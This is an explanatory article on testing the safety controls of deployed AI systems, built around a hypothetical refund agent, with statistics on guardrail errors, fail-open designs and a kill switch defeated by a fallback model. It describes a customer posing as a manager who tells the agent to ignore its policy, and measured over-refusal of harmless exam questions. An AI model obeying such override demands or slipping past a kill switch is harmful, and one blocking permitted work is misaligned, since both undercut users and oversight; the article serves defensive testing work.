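# Testing the safety controls of deployed AI systems: guardrails, judges, fallbacks and kill switches

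## What are the parts of a deployed AI system, and what is each supposed to do?

A deployed AI system is software in everyday use that relies on a trained AI model to answer questions, make recommendations or carry out tasks. Many use a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. Some are agents, meaning that the model can also call other programs, known as tools, to look up records, send messages or move money. Models make mistakes and users sometimes try to exploit them, so developers add controls around the model. Some controls check inputs and outputs, some take over when a part fails, and others stop the system if it starts to do damage. Each control needs its own tests because it can fail while the rest of the system works well.

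### Model and system

People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two often remains ambiguous. It proposes working definitions for today's neural networks. A model is a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

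On this definition, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) and any database the model draws facts from are outside the model. Filters are also components of the system, but they may contain a trained model. A single product can therefore hold several models, and a test of "the model" may cover only one of them. The boundary between model and system can also decide who is at fault. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application over obscene output and placed the fault with the system, not the underlying model.

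The same failure can also take different forms in a model and in a system built on it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. A general-purpose model may state a false historical fact. A customer-service chatbot may describe a refund policy that does not exist, and an agent may go on to pay the wrong refund.

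### A refund agent and its controls

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The agent's main model is an LLM with one tool for each task and a system prompt that sets out the refund policy. Task performance is how well the agent handles ordinary requests, which includes finding the right order, refunding the right amount and answering clearly. Four kinds of control surround the model.

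| Part | What triggers it | What it acts on | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | A customer's request | The task | A correct and useful result |
| Guardrail | Each input, output or action that reaches it | That one item | Violations stop and acceptable items pass |
| Judge | Usually a batch of finished conversations | The record of what happened | Grades that match those of careful human graders |
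| Fallback | A failed part, or a guardrail's block | The request that would otherwise go unanswered | A safe outcome for the customer despite the failure |
| Kill switch | A decision by an authorised person or program | The running system, or part of it | Activity ends promptly and in a safe state |

A **guardrail** is a check outside the main model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can block or reroute them. A violation is anything the policy says the check must catch. The retailer has three guardrails. The input guardrail is a small classifier that reads each customer message for attempts to manipulate the agent. The output guardrail checks each draft reply for other customers' personal data and for promises that are not in the refund policy. The third guardrail is a few lines of ordinary code inside the refund tool that prevent a refund from exceeding the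 price paid and hold any refund above $200 for a person to review.

OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, explains that in OpenAI's toolkit an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer, so both can miss an action in the middle. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a layer in the same position, between the tool call that the model proposes and its execution.

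"Guardrail" also has a looser meaning. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists "guidelines and guardrails" among the instructions that developers write for an agent. A prompt instruction that forbids refunds above $200 is not a guardrail in the strict sense, because it works only if the model follows it. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes a similar distinction between safety training inside the agent and an external verifier, which can catch mistakes that the trained model still makes.

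A **judge** is a model or program that grades outputs, usually after the fact, and whose grades people use as measurements. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the LLM version as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output being graded, C is the context the judge receives (such as a rubric or reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The retailer's judge reads a sample of finished conversations each night and marks each one pass or fail for accuracy, courtesy and adherence to policy. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, calls LLM judges "measurement instruments" and treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its words) and threshold as parts of the instrument. If the retailer rewrites its rubric, it has a new judge, and evidence of the old judge's accuracy no longer applies.

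**Fallback.** A fallback is what the system does when a part fails or a guardrail blocks something. It may use another model, send a fixed reply, hand over to a person or refuse. When the retailer's main model returns an error or takes longer than ten seconds, a smaller model takes over. If that fails too, the conversation goes to a member of staff. OpenAI's practical guide recommends handing over to a person when the agent has failed repeatedly, for instance to understand what the customer wants, or when the action is high-risk, such as a large refund.

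A fallback helps only with the failures that trigger it. *Refusals and fallback*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an option that retries a request on a second model when a safety classifier has declined it on the first. Only a classifier's decline triggers the retry. If the first model is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer receives the error, so the option does not protect against outages. If the second model is overloaded, the retry does not happen and the developer receives the original refusal.

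**Kill switch.** A kill switch lets an authorised person or program halt all or part of the system while it is running. The retailer's duty manager has one that revokes the agent's access to the payment system and another that ends every open session. To succeed, a stop must leave the system in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing further harm. For the retailer, this means, among other things, that every refund that has left the bank is also in the order record. The practical guide also mentions that an agent can halt itself and return control to the user. This is a cooperative stop, which depends on the agent, whereas revoking access is an enforced stop, which works whatever the agent does.

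### Terms that are easy to confuse

The same program can serve as a guardrail or as a judge. According to hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, part of a practitioners' FAQ, guardrails sit in the path of the request and typically have a few milliseconds to finish, while evaluators (judges, in the terms above) run later, feed dashboards and regression tests, and don't change the original answer. According to another entry, hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, some evaluators can do both jobs, depending on criteria such as speed and cost. Even when the program is the same, its errors have different consequences. A customer notices within seconds when a guardrail wrongly blocks a refund, but when a judge wrongly passes a conversation, the mistake goes into an average, where it is much harder to see.

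When something goes wrong, a fallback keeps the service going, while a kill switch ends it. The two can also work in sequence. For example, if the duty manager uses the kill switch to cut off the agent's access to payments, the fallback can then hand customers over to staff.

A model's own refusal and a guardrail's block are the hardest pair to tell apart from the outside. The model writes a refusal itself, while a block happens when something outside the model stops the request or the reply. The customer may see much the same apology either way, but fixing a refusal takes a different prompt or model, and fixing a block takes a different filter setting. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, Yoshioka (2025) reported that a model kept answering that it could not assist, even with all content filters off. The input was the Japanese name of a sweet pancake, which failed in one spelling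 and went through in another. Because the filters were off, the response more likely came from the model itself, although the reply alone could not confirm this.

Software labels do not always make clear which control acted. Anthropic's interface reports a classifier's intervention under the stop reason "refusal", although by the definitions above it is a block. Microsoft's *Content filtering* (October 2024 edition) describes more distinctive signals. A filtered reply carries the finish reason "content_filter", and a filtered prompt produces an error. Testers who save only the text of each reply often cannot tell which control acted.

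### Two requests, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

1. The input guardrail reads the message, finds no violation and lets it pass.
2. The main model calls the order tool, which returns the order and the price paid.
3. The model proposes a refund of $38. The code in the refund tool compares this with the price and the $200 limit, and the payment goes through.
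4. The model drafts a confirmation. The output guardrail checks it and the customer receives it.
5. That night the judge may grade the conversation, if it falls in the sample.

Neither the fallback nor the kill switch operates in a conversation like this, so a hundred thousand such conversations would give the retailer almost no information about whether either works.

Suppose a second customer, who also bought a $38 kettle, claims to be a store manager and orders the agent to ignore its policy and refund $900. If the input guardrail catches the message, the main model never receives it, the customer gets a fixed reply, and a staff member gets an alert. If the guardrail misses it, the model may still refuse. If the model accepts the story and proposes the refund, the tool's code rejects the sum because it is far above the price paid, and hands the conversation to a person. The practical guide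 describes a similar setup, where several LLM-based and rule-based checks screen a message demanding a $1,000 refund before a refund agent can act on it. OpenAI warns that a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection.

A subtler fraud would get past all of these checks. A third customer politely asks for a $38 refund on a kettle that arrived intact. The message contains no manipulation, the amount is within the limit, and the judge may well give the conversation full marks. If hundreds of people learn the trick, a jump in total refunds would signal the problem, and the operator should respond by using the kill switch on payments.

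### Hits, misses and false alarms

A guardrail is right when it flags a violation or passes an acceptable message, and wrong when it misses a violation or flags an acceptable message. Suppose the retailer tests its input guardrail on 200 old messages that staff have sorted into 20 violations and 180 acceptable ones.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 violations | 16 hits | 4 misses |
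| 180 acceptable messages | 9 false alarms | 171 correct passes |

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the guardrail catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it lets pass, here 171 of 180, or 95%. Both definitions treat a violation as the "positive" case. Some teams count a pass as positive, which swaps the two figures, so readers should check which convention another team's results use. The same table works for a judge, with "marks as a fail" in place of "blocks".

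Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. In the test above, the guardrail is right 187 times out of 200, or 93.5%. Violations are usually rarer in live traffic than in a test set. If 20 of every 2,000 messages are violations and the two rates hold, the guardrail catches 16 violations and raises 99 false alarms. It is then right about 95% of the time, while a guardrail that blocks nothing would be right 99% of the time.

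Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, also changes with the mix, from 64% in the test (16 of 25) to about 14% in the live traffic (16 of 115). Singapore AISI suggests choosing which error to weigh more heavily based on the system's purpose. A hiring tool might favour recall, another name for sensitivity, to avoid overlooking deserving candidates, while precision may matter more in content moderation.

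False alarms also add up when a request has to pass several checks. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software vendor Splunk, calculates that five guardrails in a row, each with 90% accuracy, would block 41% of legitimate traffic. That figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, which is correct only if "accuracy" means specificity and the guardrails err independently. On the same assumptions, two guardrails with the retailer's 95% specificity would block nearly 10% of honest customers.

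### Fail open and fail closed

Those rates describe a guardrail that is working. A guardrail can also crash, lose its network connection or take too long to respond, and the system then needs a rule for the traffic it would have checked. The guardrail fails open if that traffic passes unchecked, and fails closed if the traffic is stopped.

As documented in October 2024, Microsoft's filter for its Azure OpenAI service failed open. If the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request still completed without filtering and returned the normal success code. Developers could detect this by checking one field of the response for an error message. By contrast, OpenAI tells developers of authorised cybersecurity agents to fail closed, blocking a sensitive action if its review times out or is unavailable.

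Bhavsar would base the choice on the stakes, so that a check that removes personal data fails closed and one that adjusts tone fails open. This rule is sensible as far as it goes, but it is easy to apply inconsistently. The same guide tells developers to fail closed when a safety guardrail times out and to fail open, with an alert, when a guardrail exceeds its 200-millisecond budget, so a slow safety check can fall under both instructions.

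The retailer can choose separately for each control whether it fails open or closed. If the input guardrail fails closed, every customer goes to the staff queue, and staff may not keep up on a busy day. If it fails open, the agent keeps answering and the refund limit still caps the loss on any one order. The case for failing closed is stronger for the refund limit. If the code cannot read the price paid, it should refuse the refund.

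## Why does a good quality score not show that the controls work?

Suppose the retailer tries its agent on 1,000 ordinary requests and the agent handles 960 of them correctly. That 96% score is good evidence that the agent can do its task, but almost no evidence that the guardrails, the fallback or the kill switch work. These controls act in rare cases that ordinary test sets hardly contain. Their faults are often latent, meaning nothing looks wrong until someone needs the control. And when several parts protect against the same harm, a strong one can hide faults in a weak one. These are reasons for three separate sets of tests: one for the task, one for blocking, and one for failing and stopping safely.

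### Ordinary tests rarely reach the controls

If one in every hundred live messages is a violation, a random sample of 200 contains two violations on average, and about 13% of such samples contain none. If the input guardrail stopped working and every violation succeeded, the quality score would drop by about one percentage point, which is less than it typically varies by chance between samples.

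Adding violations to the test set helps only if the system reaches the control. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, warns that a branch of a task gives little evidence about a behaviour if the agents consistently leave the path before reaching it. It recommends checkpoints that separate a failure to reach the relevant state from a failure after reaching it. In a test of the retailer's $200 hold, for example, the agent might ask for a photo of the damage and the simulated customer might give up. The retailer pays no refund, so the test appears to pass even though the hold never ran. The tester has to confirm from the logs that a request for more than $200 reached the refund tool.

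This premise is weaker where violations are common. A filter on a busy public forum may process hundreds of violations a day, so an ordinary sample of its traffic would test it reasonably well.

### Faults that nobody notices

*Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines a latent fault in a car as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a set interval. It is a type of multiple-point fault, which does harm only in combination with another fault. *ISO 26262:2018 Fault Analysis In Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, notes that the hardware part of the road-vehicle safety standard requires separate metrics for latent faults and for single-point faults, which can do harm on their own.

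The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows why good results in normal operation do not prove that a safety control works. According to the official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the tank that overflowed had a gauge for staff to watch and an independent switch to stop the filling automatically if the level rose too high. That night the gauge stuck and the switch did not work. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* explains that the gauge had been sticking on and off since August, so there were signs of trouble, though nobody dealt with them properly. The switch needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, but the supplier had not made the padlock's importance clear and nobody fitted one. Staff could have filled the tank to the right level any number of times without learning that the switch did not work.

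Regular testing can miss such faults if it covers only the parts in daily use. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had a blowout preventer, a large device on the seabed for sealing the well. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says* reports that crews regularly tested the components needed for everyday drilling. Neither the rig's owner, Transocean, nor BP regularly tested the emergency systems for hidden faults. The regular tests missed disconnected wires and a drained battery in one of the preventer's control units and a miswired valve in another, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later found. These faults probably did not cause the disaster. According to Business Insurance (2014), the Board concluded that the preventer could likely have sealed the well despite the miswiring if the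 drill pipe inside it had not buckled.

The retailer could have the same problem. Suppose its payments team issues the agent a new access key, but the kill switch still revokes the old one. Refunds go through as before, the nightly scores do not change, and the duty manager discovers the fault only when trying to stop a fraud. How often the retailer needs to check for such faults depends on how long it can accept having a kill switch that doesn't work.

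Some control failures are harder to notice than others. If an input guardrail that normally blocks a dozen messages a day crashes, the count visibly falls to zero. If it keeps blocking crude attacks but misses a new kind, the count may look normal. For a kill switch that nobody has used, there is no count to watch.

### A strong part can hide a weak one

Suppose testers send a system 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 980 and would answer the other 20. A weak guardrail that catches 10% of those 20 lets 18 through, and a strong one that catches 90% lets 2 through. The system therefore handles 98.2% of the requests safely with the weak guardrail and 99.8% with the strong one. If the developer then updates the model and the new version would answer 200 of the 1,000, the weak guardrail would let 180 through and the strong one 20, assuming they still catch the same percentages.

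| | Guardrail catches 10% | Guardrail catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, which would answer 20 | 18 get through (98.2% safe) | 2 get through (99.8% safe) |
| New model, which would answer 200 | 180 get through (82% safe) | 20 get through (98% safe) |

If *a* is the share of harmful requests that the model would answer, and *s* is the share of those that the guardrail catches, the share that gets through is *a*(1 − *s*). The difference between the shares that get through the two guardrails is therefore 0.8*a*. This difference is 1.6 percentage points with the old model, which a team might dismiss as noise, but 16 points with the new model, although neither guardrail has changed.

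The catch rate that matters here is the one on requests the model would answer without the guardrail. A rate measured on all 1,000 requests can be misleading, because the crude requests that a guardrail catches easily are often ones the model would refuse anyway. If the weak guardrail catches 895 of the 980 requests that the model refuses and 2 of the 20 that it answers, its catch rate is almost 90% on the full set but only 10% on the requests that the model answers. To get the right figure, testers can switch the guardrail off in a closed test environment, keep the requests that the model answers, and run the guardrail on those. They will usually need to start with many more than 1,000 requests, since 20 cases are too few for a reliable rate.

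They also need to repeat the exercise after a model update. The table assumes that each guardrail's catch rate stays the same on the 180 newly answered requests, but that rate may change. The rate on the full set is still worth keeping as a rough guide to what would happen if the model's refusals weakened.

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a guardrail's effect on an agent's failures separately from the agent's own accuracy. On 580 scenarios, the best agent configuration reached an accuracy of 74.8, and the guardrail recovered 19.9% of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. If those rates held for the best configuration, and accuracy meant the share of scenarios done correctly, the guardrail would raise accuracy to about 79. Someone who saw only that score would not know that the guardrail leaves about four in five failures uncorrected.

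### When controls distort the quality score

Confusion also runs the other way, and a control can make it hard to tell how good the model is. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more restricted model Mythos 5. Independent evaluators could not fully test it, because its safeguards refused some benchmark prompts or sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. (The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests for a different reason, which was that Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days.)

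Evaluators then had to decide whether to count the weaker fallback model's answers as Fable 5's. Artificial Analysis (2026) did, and published a blended score of 64.9, the highest on its index. The fallback was used on about 8% of tasks. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model refused biology and cybersecurity questions so often that Vals AI also ran it with the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares Vals AI's results with the fallback on and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second with the fallback on, scoring 93.18%. Its score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which put it 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

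Neither GPQA figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts a question as wrong when a classifier intervenes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers detect these tasks and divert them to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A modest cybersecurity score for Fable 5 is therefore partly a sign that its guardrail works.

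*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long professional tasks, had the same problem. The Batch reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the overall rate would be 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

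The problem remained in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the successor model used a fallback on 195 of 262 tasks in SRE Bench. It scored 22.90%, or 10.69% with those tasks counted as failures. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 solved tasks, so the system solved 28 of the 67 tasks that did not use a fallback (42%) and 32 of the 195 that did (16%). The two groups contain different tasks, so the rates do not compare the models fairly. But the fallback rate and the separate scores for the two groups are much more informative than 22.90% alone.

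A change in a guardrail can also look like a change in the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later released it again with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that its score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, had fallen by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss was in debugging, which fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on a separate benchmark of professional-services work was flat. Mercor blames the new classifier, which it says flags more harmless coding requests. That is the most likely explanation, but Mercor does not report how many tasks were diverted, which would have confirmed or ruled it out. The retailer would face the same uncertainty if its judge's average score fell the night after it tightened its output guardrail.

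### Three regimes, three pass rules

The regimes differ in what testers put in, how they know the right answer, what they count and what they accept.

| Regime | Test inputs | Source of the right answer | Measure | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Ordinary requests, in the proportions of live traffic | Reference answers or careful human graders | Share of requests handled correctly | The average reaches a target and is no worse than the previous version's |
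| Blocking | Violations that the model would act on, and acceptable requests that resemble violations | The written policy, applied case by case by people | Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately | Each rate reaches its own minimum, with no misses on a short list of the worst cases |
| Failing and stopping safely | Faults caused on purpose, and stop orders given while the system is busy | A description of the safe state, written before the test | Whether the system reaches the safe state, and how long it takes | Every listed fault and every stop order ends in the safe state within the time limit |

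Judges belong with blocking for this purpose, because their errors are also misses and false alarms.

Combining the three results into one score can hide a control that fails completely. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 ordinary requests and gets 960 right, runs 200 guardrail cases and gets 187 right, and runs ten stop drills, all of which fail. It has passed 1,147 of 1,210 tests, or 94.8%. If its release rule requires 90%, it releases an agent that failed every stop drill. Passing all ten drills would have raised the score by less than one percentage point.

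Giving the drills more weight only partly solves this. If they made up 20% of the total, ten failures would block the release. But if the stop failed in two drills out of ten, the total would drop by only four points and stay above 92%. An average lets good customer service make up for an unreliable stop, which is wrong however the drills are weighted.

A better rule is a gate, meaning a condition that the system must meet before any other result counts. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) scores most of its tasks this way. In one task, an agent writes instructions for a machine tool. If the tool collides with something or gouges the part in simulation, the score is zero, however close the finished shape is to the target. For deployed systems, Singapore AISI similarly recommends that evaluators list the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall performance, and that developers fix and retest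 until none remains. Where no absolute threshold makes sense, it suggests comparing the system with its previous version, human performance or similar systems.

Managers often want a single score because they have a single decision to make. Requiring the system to pass all three regimes gives them a single result without averaging. But each added requirement, or gate, raises the chance of wrongly failing a sound system. If a release has to pass 20 gates, and each one independently fails a sound system 1% of the time, about 18% of sound releases will fail at least one. Gates are therefore best kept for a few serious conditions that ordinary code can check reliably, such as whether any refund went out after the stop.

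### Do only end-to-end results matter?

One could argue that the retailer should ignore the scores of individual parts and test the whole system as people use it, because what matters is whether customers get the right refunds and fraudsters get nothing. This argument has some force, since a guardrail that recognises 99% of violations is useless if its block never reaches the refund tool. Singapore AISI also advises evaluators to use a system as its users would, with all its guardrails and filters in place.

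But an end-to-end result describes the system only with its current model and users. In the example of the 1,000 harmful requests, both systems would have looked at least 98% safe in an end-to-end test before the update. Only a test of the guardrail itself could have shown that one of them would let 180 requests through afterwards. Component tests also show which part to repair. If customer data leaks, the fault may be in a tool or in the output filter, and the reply may look the same in either case.

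The history of the blowout preventer supports this reply. Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills* cites a Safety Board investigator who found that the companies had tested the device only as a whole. The investigator thought that testing each safety system separately would probably have revealed the faulty wiring and the dead battery.

Yet the same accident is evidence for end-to-end tests. The preventer failed to seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, where the device could not cut fully through it. WorkBoat reports that such buckling can happen even when a well seems safely shut in, and that a crew is unlikely to notice it. Separate tests of the wiring, the battery, or the cutting blades on a straight pipe would not have found this problem, because the fault lay in how the parts interacted.

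A quality score can include failures that the software logged as successes. In MemClaw's *PeerRank · Run “July25”* (2026), a small test by a software vendor, four of Fable 5's hundred answers came back empty, which MemClaw attributes to the model's safeguards. The interface logged all four as successes, and the judges gave them about 1 out of 10 each. The judges graded what they received, so a test of the judges alone would have found nothing wrong. Fable 5 averaged 8.11. Without the four blanks it would have averaged about 8.4, enough to overtake the model just above it.

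The retailer could lose money through a similar fault. When the duty manager revokes the main model's access to payments, the main model starts returning errors. The fallback treats these as an outage and switches to the smaller model, which has its own payment key and keeps issuing refunds. The kill switch and the fallback would each pass if tested separately. To find the fault, the retailer has to use the kill switch in a full copy of the system while simulated customers ask for refunds, then check whether any payments went out afterwards.

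## How is a guardrail tested for what it misses and what it wrongly blocks?

Testers run a guardrail on cases that people have already labeled, using a set of violations to measure what it misses and a set of acceptable requests to measure what it wrongly blocks. Building these sets is most of the work, because the results depend heavily on what they contain. In the retailer's small test on 200 old messages, its input guardrail had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The test did not show whether the guardrail does as well on Spanish messages, on honest messages that sound suspicious, or against people trying to get past it.

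### From a policy to labelled cases

A policy such as "block attempts to manipulate the agent" is too vague to test. The retailer has to break it into rules that two people would apply in the same way. One rule might prohibit messages in which the sender claims an authority that customers do not have and uses it to ask for something the refund policy forbids. Each rule then needs test messages that break it and similar ones that do not. For example, "I manage a café and the kettle we ordered arrived broken, so I'd like a refund" is acceptable, even though the sender mentions being a manager and asks for money back.

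Two people should label each case independently. If they disagree, the policy often has a gap, and it is then better to rewrite the rule than to take a vote. Each label should record the rule, the type of harm, the language and the origin of the case, so that testers can break down the results by these categories.

The list of rules limits what a test can find. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that moderation filters sort text into fixed categories and learn from finite datasets, so they can overlook subtle harm and harm in other languages. A test set built from the same categories has the same gaps. The retailer should add cases from complaints, past frauds and staff who handle refunds. Ramnauth and colleagues also stress that harm can build up over a conversation in which each message looks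 acceptable, so some test cases have to be whole conversations.

### Four separate test sets

| Set | Contents | What it measures | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | Requests that plainly break a rule | Sensitivity on the basics | A demand to refund a stranger's order |
| Borderline acceptable requests | Honest requests that resemble violations | Specificity where it is hardest to achieve | The café manager's broken kettle |
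| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of live messages | The false-alarm rate that customers will meet, and how common violations are | Messages from the past month |
| Unseen adversarial cases | New attempts by people who want to get past the guardrail | Sensitivity against determined opponents | Messages from a hired team that earns a bonus for each success |

Testers should report results for each set separately, because a guardrail could score 97% on a pool of mostly ordinary traffic and still block half of the borderline requests. The adversarial set also has to stay private. Once developers have used its cases to improve the guardrail, those cases are no longer unseen, so the testers need new ones.

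### Running the guardrail alone

Testers send each case straight to the guardrail, with the main model disconnected, and save the score, the verdict and the guardrail's version. If the main model is connected, its refusals can pass for blocks. (Whether a block then takes effect in the full system is a separate test.)

Outsiders usually cannot separate a commercial model from its guardrail, but they can compare it with another model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of Anthropic's model, sent 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 through the same software. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while 43 of the requests to Fable 5 ended in a usage-policy error. Since the software and the wording of the questions were the same for both models, Fable 5's classifiers were the likely cause.

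The guardrail should also receive its input in exactly the form it will have in production. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models and tried some of them with seven instruction templates, the fixed text that surrounds the prompt to be checked. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B on the same prompts ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, depending only on the template.

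A guardrail that is itself a language model can also fail to give a verdict. Young reports that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and allowed 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, the model presumably produced no verdict that Young's software could read. In 11.1% of its responses, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers were harmful. A request with an unreadable verdict gets through if the surrounding system fails open and is blocked if it fails closed, so testers should count such cases separately from hits and misses.

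### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and one in a thousand is a violation. Its guardrail has 95% sensitivity and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable requests. It catches 950 of the 1,000 violations and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable requests, so only 950 of its 10,940 blocks (about 9%) are correct.

The share of blocks that are correct is *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π)), where π is the share of requests that are violations, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). When violations are rare, the share of correct blocks depends mostly on *f*. With the sensitivity still at 95%, the million requests give the following results.

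| False-alarm rate | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

As with the retailer's 200 old messages, a test set with many violations makes this share look too high. If half the cases were violations, 99% of the blocks made by the guardrail with the 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. Testers should therefore calculate the share using the rate of violations in live traffic.

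Whether a low share of correct blocks is acceptable depends on the harm each kind of error causes. If a wrong block means a short wait for a member of staff and a miss means a serious fraud, ten or eleven wrong blocks for each correct one may be acceptable. The same share would be unacceptable in a guardrail that closes customers' accounts.

Misses are also hard to find in live traffic because violations are rare. In the example, the guardrail passes 989,060 requests, of which 50 are violations, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 of them on average to find one. Customers complain about false alarms, but someone whose violation got through has no reason to report it. Reviewers can shorten the search by starting with the passed requests that scored just below the blocking threshold, but this will not uncover violations that the guardrail scored as harmless, which are often more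 worrying. Most evidence about misses therefore has to come from test sets.

### Choosing the threshold

Many guardrails give each message a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable requests. Suppose the retailer receives 20,000 messages a week, of which 200 are violations, and tests an improved version of its input guardrail at four thresholds.

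| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Violations missed per week | Acceptable messages blocked per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.1% | 60 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 0.5% | 30 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 2% | 14 | 396 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 8% | 6 | 1,584 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 stops 16 more violations but blocks 297 more honest messages, or about 19 for each extra violation stopped. If a false alarm costs $2 in staff time, the change saves money only if the average miss costs more than about $37. The code in the refund tool limits the cost of most misses, so the retailer might stay at 0.7. A lower threshold would make more sense if the guardrail were the only control.

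Where a single miss could be catastrophic, nobody can sensibly quantify the harm, so developers tend to set a minimum sensitivity and accept the false alarms that result. In either case, they should choose the threshold on one part of the test cases and report the error rates on another. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit chance features of the sample, and the reported error rates will be too low.

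Thresholds also complicate comparisons between guardrails. Young found that Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate than the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B (59.9% against 48.4%), and suggested that guardrails may not benefit from size as other models do. But the smaller model caught 57.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 35.9% of harmless ones, while the larger caught 21.8% and wrongly blocked only 2.7%. The smaller model may have been more accurate only because it blocked more prompts, and almost two-thirds of the prompts were harmful. To compare the two fairly, a tester would set both to the same false-alarm rate and then measure how many harmful prompts each missed.

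### Results by category and language

The exam-question test of Fable 5 shows that an overall rate can reveal little. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects, 120 in total.

| Subject | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
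| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |

The overall rate was 36%, but no subject's rate was close to that. Adding more mathematics questions would have lowered the overall rate without any change in the classifiers. Oddly, questions about giraffes and natural selection were more likely to trigger a block than questions about viruses. With 15 questions per subject, the rates are imprecise, but chance cannot explain a difference between 0 of 45 and 15 of 15.

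Refusal rates can vary widely within a single subject. Fable 5 answered all 15 exam questions on computer security, yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity questions. This is probably because the exam tests textbook knowledge, while Vals AI's questions are closer to practical work. Testers therefore need to record what a request asks for as well as its subject.

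Results also need to be broken down by language. If the retailer's guardrail catches 846 of 900 English violations and 54 of 100 Spanish ones, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses almost half of the Spanish violations. Young tested only English prompts and cites earlier studies in which guardrails did consistently worse in other languages. English results are therefore weak evidence of how well a guardrail works in a multilingual service.

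### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Developers may have trained their guardrails on published test prompts or on similar ones. A November 2025 study by Young compared results on published and new prompts. It used 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Public collections supplied 1,300 of them, and the other 145, almost all harmful, were new. Young ran each prompt through each guardrail once.

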